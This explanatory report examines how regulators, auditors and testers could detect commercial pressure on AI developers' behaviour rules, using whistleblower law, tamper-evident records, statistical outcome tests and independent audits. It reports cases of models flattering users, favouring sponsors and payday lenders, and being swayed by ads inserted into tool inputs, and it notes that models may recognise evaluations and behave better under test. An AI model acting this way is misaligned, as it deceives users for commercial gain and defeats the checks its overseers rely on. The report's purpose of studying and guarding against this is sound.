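Later research supports the emphasis on employees but suggests that many frauds stay hidden. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), by the same three economists, estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light. Andrew Call and three colleagues found in 2018 that regulators began proceedings sooner and penalties were larger when an employee had blown the whistle. That may be partly because employees report the more serious cases. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch reported in 2020 that companies whose staff used internal hotlines more later had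 fewer lawsuits and smaller fines. An AI developer that receives no complaints about commercial pressure should probably check whether its hotline works before concluding that there is no such pressure.

Sales influence usually doesn't involve fraud that leads to recovered money, so an employee who reports it can expect the harms of whistleblowing without a financial reward. Whether AI staff will speak up therefore depends heavily on the protections they have.

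### What the law protects

California's SB 53 has the most specific protections for AI whistleblowers in the United States. Under the text on FindLaw, a developer may not use a contract to stop a "covered employee" from reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the AI law itself, and may not retaliate against one who does. The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power over the matter. The California Legislature also required large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and allowed employees who win in court to recover their lawyers' fees. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the law with making companies post employees' rights in the workplace.

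Most reports about sales influence would fall outside SB 53's whistleblower protections. A chatbot that flatters its users is unlikely to meet the 50-victim threshold for catastrophic risk in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025). The law covers employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety incidents, a group that LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* criticizes as unclearly defined. An account manager who saw a colleague buy a favorable rule would probably not be covered. Contractors often test and rate models, but legislators removed them from the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

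The European Union's protections are broader. Its whistleblower directive covers reports of breaches of EU consumer law and, since August 2026, of the AI Act. It protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees, and a "breach" can include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without being unlawful. But a report must relate to an EU rule, and an employee in San Francisco would have trouble relying on the directive.

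The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect people who report "AI security vulnerabilities or AI violations". The bill counts any breach of federal law in developing or using AI as a violation, along with any failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety or health. It sets no 50-victim threshold, so a tester who believed that a flattering model endangered vulnerable users might qualify for protection. Its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, argues that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements at AI companies deter disclosures, and 22 groups have backed the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill went to committee in May 2025, and Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists no action since.

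None of these laws clearly protects an employee who reports commercial pressure that breaks no rule and creates no serious danger. In their December 2025 letter, the Attorneys General asked for protections for employees and contractors who raise concerns about sycophancy. Those protections would come closer to covering such reports, but the request isn't binding.

If a developer publicly promises customers that no one with a growth target approves its refusal rules, an employee who knows otherwise has evidence of possible deception. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report a suspected violation of any state or federal law to the authorities or to a manager who can investigate. The law would therefore protect employees who report a published reporting line or signed attestation that they can show is false, as long as the claim is specific. A settlement could go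 further and prohibit retaliation for any report of sales influence, even if the influence is lawful.

### Accounts from inside Meta and OpenAI

Employees at AI developers have spoken to reporters despite these gaps, most fully in the New York Times investigation of ChatGPT's flattery. At Meta, the evidence includes both employees' memories and internal records. The Wall Street Journal, citing employees, reported in April 2025 that Zuckerberg had pushed staff to loosen limits on Meta's chatbots to make them more engaging. He had reportedly complained about missing out on Snapchat and TikTok and didn't want to miss out again. Meta denied that he had resisted adding safeguards.

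In January 2026 Reuters described internal messages that New Mexico's attorney general had obtained in a lawsuit against Meta. In the messages, child-safety staff objected to some romantic chatbots. One employee wrote that colleagues had pushed hard for parental controls that could switch the chatbots off, but that the AI group's leaders had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. Meta replied that the state had cherry-picked the documents, and that they showed Zuckerberg wanted to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users.

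The messages are good evidence that safety staff objected and were overruled, but weaker evidence of why. According to a meeting summary, Zuckerberg's reasons were choice and avoiding censorship, and the passages Reuters quoted don't mention revenue or usage. The competitive motive comes from the employees' recollections. A verifier with both the messages and the recollections could at least ask Zuckerberg and the AI group's leaders separately about the same meeting.

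A dispute at OpenAI is harder to interpret. In January 2026 the company dismissed a vice president who led its product-policy team and had opposed its plan for erotic conversations in ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company's stated reason was sex discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called absolutely false. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. An outsider cannot tell which account is true without seeing her objections, the answers she received and the complaint file.

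### Records that make influence checkable

A developer could routinely keep such material so that a verifier wouldn't have to depend on a lawsuit or on someone risking their job. The table lists three records that would document most informal pressure.

| Record | What each entry holds | What a verifier compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts with sales and product staff | Who spoke, when, about which rule or customer, and what they asked for | Calendars, messages, and the notes salespeople keep on their accounts |
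| Reasons for exceptions | The customer's need and safeguards, and why a free user would get the same answer | Similar requests that the team refused |
| Overruled objections | The objection in the objector's own words, who overruled it, and why | Test reports, chat channels, and interviews with testers |

Objectors should be able to make their own entries in the record, including vague ones. Before the GPT-4o launch, some testers felt only that the model was slightly off, and a form that required a measured defect would have excluded their doubts.

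The company also has to be unable to rewrite the records quietly. One method is a hash chain, which uses a hash function, a formula that turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text:

fingerprint of entry *n* = hash(entry *n* + fingerprint of entry *n* − 1)

Each fingerprint depends on all the entries before it, so changing an entry would change every later fingerprint. If the company sends the latest fingerprint to an outsider each week, the outsider can detect whether the company later alters or deletes an older entry. The method doesn't prevent someone from writing a false entry or omitting a true one.

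To find decisions missing from the log, a verifier would draw the sample from other records. The history of the training code shows when reward weights changed, and customers' account settings show who received an exception. The verifier could take every decision that involved a very large account or a launch deadline, plus a random selection of the rest, and read the messages from the weeks before each one. Salespeople's account notes may be especially useful, because a salesperson who expects the policy team to agree to a request has a good reason to write that down.

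The verifier can also estimate how many contacts are missing from the contact log, using a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose the log lists 60 contacts in a quarter, and a separate search of calendars, messages and account notes finds 50, of which 30 are also in the log. The log therefore includes 60% of the contacts the search found. If it includes the same share of all contacts, there were about 60 / 0.6 = 100. The log and the search together found 80, so about 20 appeared in neither. However, people who deliberately keep a conversation out of the log will probably keep it out of their calendars too, so the true total is likely to be higher.

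Staff who want to avoid the log can telephone, meet in person or use their own phones. Finance has had this problem for years. In December 2021 the SEC fined JPMorgan's brokerage arm $125 million because employees, including managers, had discussed business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email, and the firm had not preserved the messages. The law clearly required brokers to keep them, but AI developers have no comparable duty for conversations about model behavior.

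A developer could record calls about pending exceptions and require both people in any face-to-face conversation about them to log it separately the same day. Hiding a conversation would then take both people, and either could later report the other. The records would still omit remarks that neither person regarded as pressure, or a manager's visible irritation when someone raises a problem.

Closer recording also makes people more careful about what they write. After Spitzer published the Merrill emails, a magazine editor predicted in CNN/Money's *Brokerage probe widens* (2002) that analysts were "going to be pretty scared". Some of that fear is useful, but testers who expect an outsider to read every doubt may stop writing them down. The company would then lose the warnings as well as the evidence. Limiting routine review to messages between functions, as Merrill's monitoring system did,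 would leave testers freer to talk among themselves. A verifier could ask for the testers' messages to each other only when a particular decision looked suspicious. The first verifier should also get the company to preserve its existing messages before announcing what the review will cover.

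## Testing whether decisions and model behavior follow revenue

Some evidence of sales influence doesn't depend on written records. If expected revenue affects decisions, the decisions should differ where more money is at stake, regardless of the developer's formal structure. An outcome test is a statistical check for that difference. Economists have run such tests on stock recommendations and credit ratings without needing the firms' cooperation.

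### Stock recommendations before and after the reforms

Researchers can see what brokerage firms recommend and which companies' shares each firm has helped to sell. They could therefore check whether the recommendations changed after 2002 and 2003, when the first investment banks settled and new industry rules barred bankers from supervising analysts.

The simplest measure is how many "buy" recommendations analysts issued for each "sell". Brad Barber and three colleagues analyzed 438,000 recommendations from 463 banks and brokerage firms, according to the University of Michigan's *Stock buy recommendations from brokers who seldom give such advice fare better*. GAO's *Securities Research* (2012) reports, in its review of ten studies of the reforms, that the ratio reached 35 to 1 at one point in the late 1990s boom and had fallen to 3 to 1 by June 2003.

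The drop is less impressive than it looks, because it began in mid-2000, almost two years before the first new rule. Share prices were falling, so even an honest analyst would have found fewer stocks to recommend. The rules also made firms publish their proportions of buys, holds and sells, which gave them a reason to look balanced. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) reports that many firms also switched from a five-step rating scale to a three-step one. Some stocks may have gone from a mild "buy" to a "hold" without any analyst's opinion changing.

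A comparison group helps with some of these problems. *Conflicts of Interest, Regulations, and Stock Recommendations* (Madureira, 2004) compared the ten banks that settled in 2003 with the next ten largest firms. Both groups became less optimistic, but analysts at the settling banks started issuing negative recommendations much more often. The falling market affected both groups, so it can't easily explain the gap. Bad publicity might explain it, since it fell mostly on the banks that settled.

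Kadan and colleagues tested the conflict of interest more directly by comparing analysts whose firm had recently sold a company's securities to investors with analysts whose firm had not. Before the reforms, the analysts with the conflict were more likely to rate the company a "buy". That difference largely disappeared afterwards, although GAO notes that these analysts remained less willing than others to issue a "hold" or "sell". Similarly, an AI developer's behavior-policy team might stop granting obvious favors to large customers but still avoid writing rules that would annoy them.

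In another study that GAO reviewed, Chih-Ying Chen and Peter Chen found that, before the reforms, analysts' recommendations were more favorable when the company was raising more outside capital and when the analysts' own employer did more underwriting business. Both links weakened after the reforms but did not disappear.

Two of the studies checked whether analysts' recommendations agreed with their own forecasts. An analyst who expects high earnings relative to the share price should recommend the stock. In one study, the relationship was negative before the reforms and positive after them. A verifier at an AI developer could check whether the team's decisions match its own risk assessments. If the team rates two requests as equally dangerous but approves only the one from a large account, the verifier has found an inconsistency without deciding what the right rule is.

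This is fairly good evidence that the reforms as a whole weakened the bankers' influence. The settlement and the industry rules came within about a year of each other, so the evidence doesn't show how much each contributed. It is also unclear whether investors got more useful advice. Three of the studies examined whether following the recommendations became more profitable, and only one found signs that it had. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter*, concluded that the market had already been discounting the opinions of analysts with conflicts. Sales can therefore influence decisions even when it is hard to show that anyone lost money as a result.

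### Better ratings for bigger customers

Researchers can measure how much business each customer brings to a credit rating agency. Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured Debt Ratings*, studied securities that banks and other issuers created from pools of loans, mostly mortgages. An issuer divides each deal into layers called tranches, and the safest tranche has the first claim on the borrowers' payments. The issuer pays Moody's, S&P or Fitch to grade the tranches. An issuer that is disappointed with the grades can take its next deal to another agency.

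Efing and Hau gave each deal a single score. They estimated the extra interest that investors usually demanded for each grade, then averaged it across the deal, weighting each tranche by its size. A low score therefore means good grades. They also added up the face value of everything the issuer had paid the same agency to rate in the twelve months around the deal, and called this the shared business. Their regression was, in simplified form:

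log(deal score) = β × log(shared business) + measures of risk + issuer effect

If customers who bring more business get better grades, β should be negative. The measures of risk include how many borrowers had fallen behind on the loans and whether anyone had insured the deal. The issuer effect accounts for anything constant about an issuer, such as its reputation, so the regression effectively compares how different agencies treated the same issuer. The comparison is possible because issuers split their business unevenly among agencies. Between 1999 and 2011, for example, Bank of America gave S&P 76% more business than it gave Fitch.

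Across 1,404 pairings of a deal with an agency, β was −0.285 and statistically significant. Efing and Hau calculate that a one-standard-deviation increase in shared business was associated with a 41% better score, although converting the logarithm exactly gives about 34%. On an average deal, that difference amounts to only three or four hundredths of a percentage point of interest. The effect was larger for complex deals, where favors are harder to spot, and during the credit boom of 2004 to 2006.

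A simpler comparison gave a similar result. Moody's graded an average of 33% of each deal below AAA, its top grade, but only 26% in deals from the tenth of its clients that brought it the most business. Those clients' loans were no better, since their borrowers fell behind slightly more often in the deals for which Efing and Hau had data.

Favoritism is the most natural explanation, but the causation could partly run the other way, since an issuer may give more work to an agency whose honest method happens to suit its deals. The issuer effect can't rule this out, because the match is specific to one issuer and one agency. The study also measures only relative favors, so Efing and Hau would have found nothing if an agency had inflated every customer's grades equally.

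A regulator who obtained an AI developer's exception files and its revenue from each customer could run almost the same regression, with approval or refusal as the outcome. The closest equivalent of the issuer effect would come from comparing several developers' responses when a customer asked them all for the same exception. The regulator could then check whether the developers that the customer paid most approved its requests more often. But there might be too few requests to analyze. With the 22 requests from large customers and 39 from others in the invented posting page, a regulator could adjust for only one or two differences in need or safeguards.

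### Sending matched requests to a model

Outsiders can't see the exception files, but they can open accounts and compare the answers each one gets. A tester writes requests close to the line between what the rules allow and forbid, such as questions about drug doses or security flaws, and sends each request, word for word, from accounts that differ only in customer type, subscription plan or whether they show ads. People who don't know which account received an answer decide whether it is a refusal.

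Suppose a model refuses 20% of 2,000 requests from free accounts and 17% of the same 2,000 requests from business accounts. These numbers are invented. The difference is 3 percentage points, and its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance, is:

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 2,000 + 0.17 × 0.83 / 2,000) ≈ 0.012, or 1.2 points

Dividing the difference by the standard error gives a z-score of about 2.4. If the model treated both accounts alike, a gap at least this large would appear in about 1.5% of such tests. The plausible range for the true gap is wide, from about 0.6 to 5.4 points. To detect a 1-point gap with the same confidence, the tester would need about 18,000 requests per account type.

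The formula assumes that every answer is independent. If the tester sent 200 different requests ten times each, a handful of unusual requests could produce the whole gap, so the tester should calculate the error from the difference on each request. A tester who compared 20 pairs of customer types would also have roughly a one-in-four chance of getting at least one z-score this high by luck.

Even a gap that is certainly real shows only that the accounts get different treatment. It doesn't prove sales influence, because the developer may have a good reason for the difference. Some comparisons leave more room for innocent explanations than others.

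| Accounts compared | What could explain a gap besides revenue |
|---|---|
| Free with ads and free without ads | Different message limits, or different past chats |
| Free and paid | A different model, or more computing time per answer |
| Consumer and business | Identity checks, contract terms, or instructions the business wrote |
| One country before and after ads arrive | A model update or a new local law in the same months |

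ChatGPT is unusually well suited to the comparison in the first row because OpenAI lets Free users turn ads off in exchange for fewer daily messages. A tester could open several hundred Free accounts, randomly choose which ones turn ads off, and ask all of them the same shopping questions. If the accounts with ads recommended advertisers' products more often, OpenAI's pledge that ads do not influence answers would be in serious doubt.

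Comparing a change over time with the change in a control group rules out some other explanations. Suppose refusals fall from 20% to 16% in a country where ads have just arrived and from 20% to 18% in a country without them. The extra fall is 2 points. With 2,000 requests in each country before and after, its standard error is about 1.7 points, so z is about 1.2 and chance could easily explain the result. This design needs more data than a comparison of two percentages because all four percentages are uncertain.

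OpenAI introduced ads in different countries at different times, which made such a comparison possible. But if OpenAI serves the same model everywhere, the comparison can detect only country-specific changes and would miss any training that made the model better for advertising in general.

### What studies of commercial bias have found

Several recent studies show that a model will favor a sponsor when its instructions suggest it. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as travel-booking assistants for a company that earned commission from certain airlines. Each model could recommend a sponsored flight or a similar one at roughly half the price, and its instructions encouraged but did not require it to favor the sponsors. Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude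 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time to users who seemed wealthy and 49% of the time to users who seemed poor.

This experiment tested whether models go along with a commercial suggestion, not whether revenue had affected the developers' own rules. It is relevant because one sentence in a model's standing instructions can change its recommendations without any retraining or edit to the published rules, so a verifier would have to see those instructions too.

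*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on ten open models and two from OpenAI. The open models chose the sponsored flight in 47% of trials, but in only 1% when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. The request did not have to mention sponsorship, which suggests that much of this bias is shallow. In another experiment, the models were instructed to promote payday lenders, and the user described financial distress. Both OpenAI models promoted the lenders in all 200 trials.

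The replication also shows how much errors can distort an outcome test. Maier and colleagues made three unnoticed errors in their first version, and each one moved a result by tens of percentage points. In one case, the model they used as a judge reached its length limit before giving its verdict, so the rate of sponsored recommendations came out at 4.7% when it should have been around 65%. Errors that large would hide a 3-point gap in refusals. Testers should publish their code and have people check a sample of the verdicts.

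In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews 117 shopping questions drawn from real chatbot conversations, repeating each question three times. ChatGPT named a personal favorite in 79% of the answers that recommended a product, compared with 7% for Gemini. But two of ChatGPT's answers to the same question shared only about 18% of their products on average, so a difference between one answer from a free account and one from a paid account is almost worthless as evidence.

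They also sent the questions through the companies' APIs, the connections that software developers use. For ChatGPT, the API and the consumer version shared an average of only 12% of the websites they cited. Tests through an API are cheaper and easier to control, but their results may not hold for the app most people use. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues didn't compare answers with and without ads, so their results don't show whether advertising affected anything.

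There is less data on ads themselves. *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, a study by the marketing-software company SE Ranking, found ads on about 26% of 50,006 commercial prompts. When ads appeared, the advertiser was missing from the answer's cited sources 96% of the time. This is mildly reassuring, but the study has no ad-free group, so we can't tell whether ChatGPT would have cited those advertisers less than about 4% of the time without the ads.

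A model may also favor large advertisers even when no one has paid for this. *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (2026) used matched pairs of search queries and ads to compare the relevance scores a model gave different advertisers. For 878 job ads, the average score was 65.8% with one job platform's name and 63.1% with another's. Prominent advertisers did better in some comparisons, perhaps because the model's training data contained more about them. Outside companies can also add a commercial slant. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines services that insert ads into the material a model processes while using outside tools. These ads could lead a model to promote a product without its developer earning anything.

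### Checking models against their published rules

Testers can also compare a model's answers with the rules its developer has published. *SpecEval* (Ahmed et al., 2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' guidelines and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. Such gaps are at least as likely to come from imperfect training as from commercial pressure.

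A model's failures to follow its developer's rules would be more suspicious if they served the developer's commercial interests. A tester could sort the rules into those likely to lose the developer users or sales and those that aren't. The rule against flattery would go in the first group, and a rule about formatting mathematics would go in the second. If a new model became worse at following the first group but followed the second as well as before, the tester would have a reason to ask who had changed the training. The GPT-4o update might well have shown this pattern.

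### What outcome tests miss

The most important favors to customers may be in versions of a model that outsiders can't reach. A bank or government agency can negotiate its own instructions and exceptions, and use the model only on its internal systems. Sending matched requests through ordinary accounts would not reveal those terms. A verifier would need to test the custom version or see the developer's records of the exceptions.

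Some differences in how a model treats customers are also legitimate, such as a hospital's access to answers about lethal doses. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) discusses an example that OpenAI's Model Spec labels compliant, in which a shop's assistant steers customers to the shop's own products. The slant comes from an instruction that the published rules allow any shop to give, though the shop's customers might reasonably object to it. The better test is whether a small shop could get the same treatment as a large one.

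Needham and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* that leading models could tell test transcripts from real ones much better than chance. If a model recognized test requests and answered them all more carefully, it might treat the matched accounts alike, and the test would miss a difference that real customers experience. A developer could also identify the testers' accounts and handle them separately. Testers could make both problems less likely by using ordinary accounts to send questions that real people have asked, spread over several weeks.

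Developers hold data that would help with this, and European researchers may soon be able to request some of it. In August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. As Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain, this subjects it to independent audits and gives researchers rights to data. Those rights relate to risks to the public, including risks to online shoppers, so they would suit a study of advertising better than one of exceptions for business customers.

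Comparing accounts cannot detect influence that changes the rules for everyone. The GPT-4o update made ChatGPT more flattering to free and paying users alike, so matched accounts would have shown no gap. A tester who asked the model the same questions every week would have noticed the change but not learned the reason for it.

One way a verifier could look for revenue's influence is to check whether an AI developer accepts more risk in profitable uses, such as companionship apps, than in uses that earn little. A study by Cornaggia and colleagues, described in Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*, made a similar comparison between categories of debt rated by Moody's. From 2000 to 2008, securities built from pools of loans were the agency's largest source of revenue, and they defaulted unusually often compared with other debt of the same grade. The comparison would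 be harder to make for AI because, unlike with defaults, there is no agreed way to count the harm from a chatbot that is too agreeable.

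## Choosing the verifier and combining the tools for an AI developer

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily must send the regulator an audit of their emissions every year. The factory normally chooses and pays the auditor. Before 2009 an audit reportedly cost as little as $200 to $300, which was less than it cost to take the readings, so some auditors evidently weren't taking them all. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which the researchers and the regulator changed these arrangements.

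The experiment included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, and about half kept the old system. At the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central pool. The flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) covered the cost of the work and left a small profit. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

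Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, an air pollutant. When the colleges measured a sample of these plants, 59% of the readings exceeded the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit, and the new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully about plants that had not hired them, so the improvement didn't come from using better auditors.

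Plants under the new system also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an honest audit because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme readings.

These results show roughly how much the verifier's incentives matter. If the auditors' errors all favored the plants, a reading over the limit had about a 65% chance of passing under the old system and 14% under the new one. A pass would then raise an outsider's belief that a plant was within the limit from 50% to about 61% under the old system and 88% under the new one, by the formula for the worth of a clean report.

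### How far the result carries over

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay had an effect of its own, but they did not randomize that step. The experiment also lasted only two years and relied on a regulator that could close a plant. No regulator can currently penalize an AI developer just for letting revenue influence a rule.

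A bigger difference is that no one can measure a motive the way a college can re-measure a chimney. A second verifier could still re-check facts, such as who approved a reward signal, whether that person had a growth target, and whether a message mentioned a contract renewal. But two honest verifiers might disagree about whether the message amounted to pressure, so it would make sense to tie a verifier's pay to the accuracy of its facts but not to its judgments.

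In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms worked at the plants. There are only a handful of leading AI developers and not many more organizations that could audit them, so a randomly assigned auditor would be more likely to know the developer it audits.

### Who selects, pays and dismisses the verifier

Letting the developer choose its verifier is the quickest option, and it has brought outsiders into AI companies without a new law. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company has given a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, access similar to an employee's. But a verifier that hopes to be invited back has a reason to go easy on the company, even if it charges nothing. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that a verifier whose pay doesn't depend on the result may still need the developer's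 goodwill to get access to future models.

Joint selection, as in the investment banks' settlement and Facebook's 2019 order, only partly solves this problem. The company usually proposes the candidates, so a firm that wants this kind of work benefits from a reputation for being easy to deal with.

If a regulator chooses the verifier, the company can't look for a lenient one. But the regulator may pick badly or have its own interest in the outcome. The US government has tried to get Anthropic to loosen its limits on Claude, so a federal agency that chose Anthropic's verifier would be acting for a large, dissatisfied customer. A state attorney general suing a developer might prefer a hostile verifier. Gujarat's random draw largely avoids both problems if someone credible decides which verifiers are in the pool.

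The best way to choose an AI developer's verifier would probably be to draw one at random from a list that a regulator or court has approved. The developer could object to a candidate only by naming a specific conflict of interest, such as work for a competitor. The verifier would serve a fixed term of perhaps three years, and only the regulator or court could dismiss it.

Brundage and colleagues discuss paying for verification through insurers, pools run by regulators, industry-wide levies, or fees from business customers in sensitive sectors. They don't recommend any of these because there is little evidence on how well they work. Fees from business customers would be a poor choice for checking sales influence, since those customers may be the ones receiving favors. Insurers would care about losses they have to cover, which might not include the harm from a flattering chatbot. A levy on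 all large developers, with fees set in advance, comes closest to the Gujarat pool.

The verifier's other income also matters. Auditing rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. Brundage and colleagues suspect that AI may need a higher threshold because there are so few clients. They would also bar lead auditors from owning shares in the developer, keep auditing strictly separate from consulting, and require a waiting period before people move between auditor and developer.

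Whether a verifier is suitable depends on what it is auditing, as Anthropic's partnership with the consulting firm Accenture shows. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) presents Accenture's experience of helping businesses and governments deploy AI as an advantage. That experience probably helps in testing a model's safeguards, but a firm that earns its revenue from business customers should not check whether those customers get special treatment. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

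Whoever re-checks the verifier's work should have nothing to gain from the result. The colleges in Gujarat were certified for a different class of plant, so they could not gain clients by discrediting the auditors. For AI, Brundage and colleagues suggest an oversight body like the one that inspects the auditors of US public companies. It would have the power to withdraw an auditor's credentials.

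### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues published a proposal for outside auditors to use confidential information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security and compare its practices with relevant standards. Several co-authors work for evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain business from the plan, but these co-authors also know better than most what current assessments lack.

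The proposal is broader than the disclosure laws. Its four categories of risk are deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the system, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. It would cover a chatbot that flatters lonely users. Auditors would also examine the organization, including who is responsible for what and what incentives the people who wrote the documents had.

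An audit should cover more than a company's most visible product. The developer may also have versions adapted for particular customers, which is where exceptions for large accounts are likely to be. A good result for the main chatbot reveals little about those versions.

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can support. The third column of the table applies them to sales influence.

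| Level and duration | What the auditor sees of decision-making | Claim about sales influence it could test | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, a few weeks | Organization chart, written statements, interviews with key staff | Reporting lines are as published. | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, months | Decision records, escalation logs, interviews across departments | Sampled rules and launches went through the stated process. | $1 million or more |
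| 3, several years | Any decision, all relevant staff, internal messages about safety and security | Sales and product staff did not put informal pressure on the team. | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, continuous | Meeting notes, unannounced inspections, several separately chosen audit teams | The same claim, even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors | Several million dollars a year |

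At level 1, the auditor largely accepts the company's statements. At level 2, the auditor can find gaps between policy and practice, but assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving it and could miss long-running concealment. Informal pressure mostly shows up in messages, so a credible test needs level 3 access.

Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 would be very difficult in early 2026 and might become feasible in early 2027. Much of the difficulty is technical, such as accounting for all of a company's computing power to rule out secret training runs. A check on sales influence instead needs pay files, approval histories and messages, which regulators have been reading for decades. A developer could therefore give auditors level 3 access to its behavior-policy decisions while its other audits stayed at level 2. The agreement would have to cover salespeople's account notes and product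 managers' messages, since a company could argue that these aren't about safety or security.

A narrower approach is to check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes this kind of compliance review from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework is good enough. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had already committed to compliance reviews when the paper appeared. A compliance review can test for sales influence only if the framework addresses it. For example, a developer could state in its framework that no one with a revenue, usage or retention target can approve a refusal rule, which a reviewer could then check.

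### Audits under way in late 2026

The closest thing to such an audit so far is METR's work at Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have been working in the company's offices with its equipment and internal tools. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research, not whether sales influence its rules.

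METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that evidence was redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can't check the redacted evidence, but they know how much is missing.

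METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A verifier that the company chose can evidently contradict it, although finding a broken promise would have been more serious.

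The terms of such work are still disputed. Reuters found that OpenAI and Anthropic had tried to control what outside evaluators publish, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026). OpenAI defended cuts as a way to protect confidential information.

More audits will probably follow. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed a White House accord that commits each to work with an "independent external auditor" and set up a board committee to evaluate the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the government announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

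*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have since agreed to hire their auditors by December 31. They also aim for a board committee to review compliance by the end of January, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The accord covers controls on what models can do and whether they behave as intended. It lets the companies choose their own auditors, and its published terms don't mention pay, sales staff or growth targets. No audit published by early December 2026 appears to have tested for sales influence.

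### One check for a hypothetical developer

The fictional developer on the sample posting page received 61 requests for exceptions in one quarter, or 244 a year at that rate. If each file took four hours to read, one person could read them all in about 980 hours, roughly half a year's work. The verifier would then not need to sample exceptions, though sampling would still be useful for changes to reward signals.

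The developer could publish its reporting lines, pay rules and exception counts, preserve its messages, and have the people responsible sign attestations for each release. A verifier drawn at random would then collect evidence from records that the behavior-policy team doesn't control, such as finance files and salespeople's notes. The verifier would interview the testers and launch managers separately, and employees could contact it without telling the company.

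A second team sends matched requests to the model from ordinary accounts. It submits its results before it sees any company files, so the company's explanations can't influence them. Someone else repeats the first verifier's work on 20% of the files, starting from the original records.

The verifier should use the evidence that is easiest to gather to decide what to investigate first. For example, if large customers get more exceptions than small ones with the same needs, it can start with the messages about those exceptions. If the company withholds a record without a good reason, the verifier should report the claim as unproven and say why.

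| Channel | Best tool | What it would show | What it would miss | What could be public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Published page, checked against approval histories | An approver with a growth target | An approver who guesses what the boss wants | Job titles and the number of errors found |
| Pay | Examination of bonus plans and performance reviews | Rewards for sales, usage or fast launches | Hopes of a better-paid product job | The criteria for bonuses |
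| Budget | Examination of budget files, with interviews | Who cut testing, and the reason given | Tests that nobody dared to ask for | Testing hours for each release |
| Contacts | Message search, compared with the contact log | Pressure in writing, and contacts missing from the log | Conversations that left no trace | Contacts logged and contacts found |
| Launch deadlines | Separate interviews, with the record of overruled objections | A launch over an unresolved objection | Doubts that testers kept to themselves | Launches delayed and objections overruled |
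| Exceptions for large customers | Outcome test on all the exception files | Higher approval rates for larger accounts with the same needs | A rule reworded so that nobody needs an exception | Approval rates by size of customer |
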